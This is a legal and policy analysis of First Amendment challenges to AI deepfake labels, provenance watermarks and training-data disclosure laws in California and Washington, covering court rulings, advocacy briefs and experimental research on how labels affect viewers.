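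EPIC also disputed the view, which FIRE shares, that the remedy for a political lie is to answer it publicly. It argued that viewers struggle to recognize a good deepfake, that falsehoods spread faster than corrections, and that social media algorithms may never show the correction to the people who saw the fake.

EPIC said little about the labels themselves. It argued that the court could strike the label requirement and leave the bans in force. That would have been bad for satirists, because the law let them publish only with a label.

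The final ruling went further against California than the first. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, August 29, 2025), Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest, citing the Biden robocall and expert evidence that deepfakes can confuse voters or persuade them to stay home. But he held that California had not shown that milder measures would fail. The state's expert said that false impressions from deepfakes persist and spread too quickly to correct. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, as a remedy already working at scale. Mendez also held that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fabrications that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. In his view, that flaw affected every use of the law, which defeated EPIC's request to weigh the uses separately.

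California asked Mendez to treat the satire label as a political disclosure and apply the easier test from campaign-finance law. He refused, writing that a mandatory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". He added that strict scrutiny would apply even if the label resembled campaign disclosure. That remark is hard to reconcile with *Citizens United*. The decisions he cited for it concerned pregnancy centers, charitable fundraisers and social media reports, not election ads. His point about jokes is more persuasive, but it doesn't apply to fakes that aren't meant to be funny.

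No disclaimer provision survived. The state offered to give up the type-size rule and keep the satire label, but Mendez answered that California would then be labeling jokes while leaving more harmful fabrications unlabeled. He also struck down the audio notice he had left in place in 2024, because it applied only to candidates who fabricated recordings of themselves. He objected that both labels covered too few speakers. A state could take this as a reason to require a modest label on all materially deceptive election content, but such a law would still have to satisfy strict scrutiny in his court.

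The order is narrower than the opinion. It bars California from enforcing AB 2839, but only against Kohls and the two other plaintiffs, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humor.

### The appeal concerns a different law

Earlier that August, Mendez had struck down a companion statute, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. According to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, he held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed on September 19, 2025, and filed its opening brief in January 2026, according to the timeline in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page kept by Kohls's lawyers. The briefs deal with AB 2655, so the ruling against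 the satire label appears to stand. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have decided the appeal.

FIRE joined the case in March 2026 with TechFreedom, a technology policy group. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), which does not discuss labels, argues first that Section 230 overrides the removal duty. If the Ninth Circuit agrees, it can decide the case without reaching the First Amendment, and its decision will not address disclaimers.

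The rest of the brief repeats two of FIRE's arguments from 2024 with newer evidence. FIRE and TechFreedom argue that no deepfake has meaningfully affected a US election, citing among other work a review of 78 election deepfakes by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They also argue that the public already detects and refutes political deepfakes quickly. Mendez had found a compelling interest without proof that a deepfake had changed an election result, so the two sides disagree about how much harm a state must show before it acts.

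Senate Republicans ran an ad in which an AI version of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, spoke words that the real Talarico had written. Labeling the ad as AI-generated would be accurate, but it might lead some viewers to conclude that he never wrote the words.

FIRE and TechFreedom list public rebuttal, digital literacy programs and other responses to misinformation as less restrictive measures than removal. They leave out labels, even though a labeled video stays online. The omission is consistent with FIRE's view that labels also restrict speech, but it gives up an argument Mendez used in 2024, when he cited California's own labels as a milder alternative to its ban.

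### Do labels mislead voters?

Experiments give moderate support to FIRE's prediction that a label will make viewers distrust honest content.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Much of the distrust came from participants assuming that AI had written the headlines without human supervision. A label that explained what the AI did might therefore do less damage than the FCC's phrase "in whole or in part", which invites the same assumption.

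Political ads seem to produce a similar penalty. In *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates*, Babwah Brennen and colleagues (2024) showed people ads from fictional candidates, some with disclaimers based on state laws. The disclaimers lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who ran the ad. This finding supports FIRE's warning that campaigns will avoid even harmless uses of AI, though supporters of disclaimers may welcome the penalty when the ad is deceptive.

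Other results suggest that a label may have little effect in either direction. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label naming the author as AI or human believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive or accurate people found the message. The study tested written arguments, which readers can assess on their merits, whereas a fabricated video is false evidence about a person.

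Labels also don't fully counter false evidence. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a video of someone appearing to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. Most of those warned that the video was a deepfake still relied on it when judging guilt, including some who believed the warning.

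FIRE's other prediction, that unlabeled fakes will gain credibility, has less direct support. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked false headlines seem more accurate. The warnings came from fact-checkers and were about whether the headlines were true, not whether AI was used, so the result only suggests what might happen if voters got used to AI labels.

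A state may find these experiments harder to answer than FIRE's own predictions. If California or another state says its label protects voters from deception, it must explain why people who read and believe a warning are still influenced by the fake. The state could more easily defend the label as a way to tell voters that a recording is synthetic, since most people seem to believe the label. But it would then have to persuade a court that this knowledge is important enough to justify compelling political speech, even when it does not change what voters think of the candidate.

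## Are required watermarks and provenance data compelled speech?

A hidden marker avoids most of what troubled Judge Mendez about California's satire label, because it takes up no space on the screen and doesn't change the picture for viewers who never look for it. FIRE still objects to requiring one. It wrote in 2025 that the rule against compelled speech covers "even just metadata", because compulsion undermines people's "fundamental autonomy to control their own expression". That reason applies whether or not an audience notices the marker.

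### Washington's HB 1170

FIRE took this position to the Washington State Legislature, where Representative Clyde Shavers sponsored HB 1170, a bill modeled on California's SB 942. The 2025 version copied that law's million-user threshold and its three duties on providers. The legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1170* (2025) lists John Coleman of FIRE among the witnesses against the bill.

As with similar bills in other states, FIRE mainly objected that this one covered nearly all AI-made media and addressed no specific problem. It also argued that the bill would miss the people most likely to deceive, who could use AI tools from other states or countries or make realistic fakes by other means.

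Supporters told the committee that consumers have a right to know what is real and that the bill would give people some comfort about deepfakes. These broad aims don't explain why a harmless cartoon needs a marker.

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) narrowed the bill by removing the detection tool, the optional visible label and the list of facts that the marker had to convey. Instead, the provider must embed provenance data that lets a user assess whether its system created or materially altered the content, and only as far as this is "commercially and technically reasonable". A provider can meet its duty to make the data hard to remove by using a common technical standard. The bill gives the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, as an example.

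Coleman testified against the bill again that January. The changes reduced what a provider must say but did not address FIRE's main complaint, because the duty still applies regardless of what the content shows. The final text has no findings about fraud, elections or any other specific harm.

The Senate passed the bill 46 to 3 on March 4, 2026, and the House gave final approval 55 to 38 on March 11, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026). The certified copy has no governor's signature, so it does not confirm that the bill became law. A Washington bill can become law without a signature if the governor does not veto it. The text sets a start date of February 1, 2027.

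### Who is speaking?

California's Act is a harder case for FIRE's reasoning than FIRE's statement about metadata suggests, partly because either the provider or the user could claim to be the speaker. The Act places the duty on the provider, and the marker names the provider and its system, so nobody would mistake it for the user's opinion. A user could still object, as George Maynard did over his license plate, that the state is using their property to carry a message, but few users would object to information such as a version number.

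The provider's own objection depends on whose expression the picture is. FIRE holds that developers have rights in what their chatbots produce. If a picture is partly the developer's speech, the marker resembles a publisher's name on a title page, and requiring it is a familiar kind of compulsion in which the state makes a speaker identify itself.

FIRE also compares AI to the camera and the printing press. On that view, the picture belongs to the user, and California is ordering a toolmaker to mark its users' work. This is FIRE's better argument because the user may be an artist or a protester whose speech has full protection. However, this part of the Act places no duty on the user, so the provider might have to sue on the user's behalf. Courts sometimes allow that, as in 1988, when the Supreme Court let booksellers raise their customers' rights against a Virginia law on displaying sexually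 explicit books.

### Is machine-readable data a message?

FIRE is probably right that data can be speech. The Supreme Court treated the sale of pharmacy records as speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), and the Second Circuit held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that computer code can be speech. A latent disclosure contains a company's name and a date, which the legislature expects people to read using software.

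*Corley* also helps California. The court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. California could similarly describe the marker as a working part of the product that lets software check a file. A court that accepted this description would probably apply intermediate scrutiny.

A hidden marker also places little burden on the user's message. It does not interrupt anyone, unlike the percentages that fundraisers had to disclose to donors in *Riley*. FIRE's warning that disclosure will taint honest users is weaker when the audience has to look for the disclosure.

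Starting in January 2027, California will require large platforms to show provenance data to their users. A hidden marker embedded by the provider will then reach viewers as something close to a visible label. The provider and the platform will have separate duties, but the person who posted the picture will experience them as one. If FIRE challenged the Act, it would do better to attack both duties together.

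### The case about training data

A lawsuit over another AI law may determine whether California can call the marker commercial speech. AB 2013, which the state enacted in 2024, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there was, and whether it included copyrighted material or personal information. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025.

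xAI argued that the law compels it to speak and to give up trade secrets. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it also alleged viewpoint discrimination, because California exempts some security and military systems while requiring disclosure about a model for creative writing.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, even though they do not propose a sale, because they help the public compare models. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to influence its models' output. Bernal answered that the remarks about biased data came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that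 nothing in the statute's wording showed that aim.

He applied intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* (1980), the test for commercial speech, rather than the lenient *Zauderer* test. He was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He held that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but wrote that it had a "distinct possibility of prevailing". Later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California requires more disclosure than it needs.

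xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and asked for strict scrutiny. California replied in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which, like FIRE, litigates for free speech, took California's side. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes its view that courts should give relaxed review to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

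The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST, 2026) filed a brief with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, comparing the summaries to ingredient labels. xAI had objected that it has no economic reason to publish them, and LASST answered that drug makers have no economic reason to publish side effects either. LASST relied heavily on *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law requiring drug manufacturers to report price information. The court treated those reports as commercial speech because they gave product-specific information and had "no independent expressive meaning".

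The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, and AB 2013 remains in force. That month, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the same court let California require companies under its climate rules to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

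FIRE does not appear to have filed a brief in the xAI case, but its argument in *X Corp.* would support xAI. FIRE argued there that information does not become commercial speech just because customers would find it useful.

### Why a mark in a user's picture is different

Suppose an activist uses an image generator to make a poster of a flooded city. AB 2013 requires the developer to describe its training data on its own website, which doesn't change the poster, while the AI Transparency Act requires the developer to put a marker in the poster itself.

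The facts in the marker are as plain as those in a training summary, and probably plainer. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), by two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that judges are more comfortable with disclosures that tell users how a product works than with those that embed the government's own judgment. A timestamp easily fits the first category.

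California may have more difficulty defending the marker than the training summary, which helps customers choose between products. The activist has already chosen a system and knows it made the poster, so the marker mainly informs strangers who may never buy anything from the developer. Because those strangers are looking at a political message, the commercial tests may not apply under *Riley*.

LASST also defended AB 2013 on grounds that do not transfer well to the activist's case. It argued that a speaker's autonomy is not at stake in commercial disclosures, but FIRE would invoke the activist's autonomy. It also pointed out that xAI writes its own summaries and can add any explanation it likes, whereas the activist can write a caption but does not control the marker's content.

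California's best reply comes from Bernal's order, where he wrote that the training summaries help people decide whether to use a model "or rely on information produced by" it. A stranger who wonders whether the flood really happened is deciding whether to rely on the model's output. California could add that labels often inform people after a sale, as when the next tenant reads a mercury notice on a light bulb. The analogy is reasonable, but a light bulb doesn't express its owner's views. Even if California won the xAI case completely, a court could still treat the poster differently.

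### Can the marker expose an anonymous speaker?

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Anonymity is an obvious concern with a permanent marker, although FIRE did not raise it in its article on HB 1170.

California has addressed much of the concern about identifying users. SB 1000 leaves the user's name out of the required data. It also bars providers from requiring people to share more personal information than compliance strictly requires in order to use their AI systems or checking tools, as Morrison Foerster explains. Under Washington's final bill, a provider may not be required to include information about an identifiable person.

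The remaining risk comes from California's "unique identifier". If each file has its own number and the provider records which account produced it, someone could use a subpoena to find out who made an anonymous poster. The list of required data does not include such a record, but many online services keep logs for their own reasons.

Privacy and traceability conflict here. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, asked Washington to specify that the identifier must be unique to each piece of content, since a provider might otherwise use one number for everything. That would make the marker more informative and an individual file easier to trace. In the same letter, Consumer Reports objected to a draft clause that would have let detection tools reveal personal data where preventing it was not technically feasible. Washington avoided both problems by dropping the identifier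 and the detection tool.

An anonymity challenge to the California Act as a whole would therefore be weak. A user would have a stronger case if someone had subpoenaed their account records, although the complaint would be partly about the subpoena.

### Do the markers work?

Reliability matters in court because even intermediate scrutiny requires a law to directly advance the state's interest. In a 2025 discussion of election bills, FIRE wrote that "no reliable technology exists to detect whether media has been produced by AI". It feared that candidates would use the bills to challenge any ad they disliked.

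That statement is a fair warning about software that tries to identify AI-generated files without a marker. Checking for a marker is easier because the provider knows what it embedded. An intact marker is good evidence that a particular system produced the file, but a missing one proves very little, since the file may be genuine, come from another company's system, or have lost its marker. SB 1000 reflects this limit by replacing the Act's "AI detection tool" with a "disclosure verification tool".

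The two main kinds of marker fail in different ways. Metadata that follows the C2PA standard carries a cryptographic signature, so software can detect whether someone has altered the record, but a screenshot does not preserve the record. A watermark in the pixels or sound can survive many ordinary edits, though a determined person may be able to remove or imitate it. A provider can use both, but this protects better against accidental loss than against deliberate removal.

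Opponents of HB 1170 made this point in both years. In 2025 they told the committee that the bill required technology that did not exist, because nobody had a foolproof watermark. In 2026 they said that companies were moving away from watermarking and that users would get "a false sense of security". Most of these witnesses represented businesses that would have to comply, or those businesses' trade groups, but supporters also acknowledged limits. Consumer Reports noted that a detection tool helps only people who know which company's tool to use, and it urged Washington to make platforms display the data, as California will.

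The Act had an uneven start in California. Two weeks after it took effect, Compliance Week published *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026).

Supporters answer that a marker can be useful without stopping every fake. Consumer Reports described scams that used AI imitations of celebrities, including one in which a person reportedly lost $690,000 after seeing a fake Elon Musk endorse an investment. It also tested six voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical safeguard to confirm the speaker's consent. Scammers can evidently use ordinary commercial tools, and a marking rule would catch those who don't remove the marker, though it would miss more careful ones, as FIRE predicted.

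Supporters also say compliance costs little. They told Washington's committee in 2025 that large companies had already implemented the requirements, and that many faced similar ones in the European Union. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that state senator Josh Becker, who sponsored California's law, worked with EU lawmakers on the rules, and that both sets took effect in early August 2026. This weakens any claim that the markers are unduly burdensome, but it also gives FIRE an argument under strict scrutiny, because a state has less need to compel what companies are already doing.

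SB 1000 tried to close one gap by extending the duty to AI systems with fewer than a million users, which a scammer might otherwise have chosen. It covers small developers whose users have deceived nobody, but not someone who runs an AI model on their own computer and strips out the marking. California has thus partly answered FIRE's point about evasion by making the law broader, and FIRE also objected to the law's breadth.
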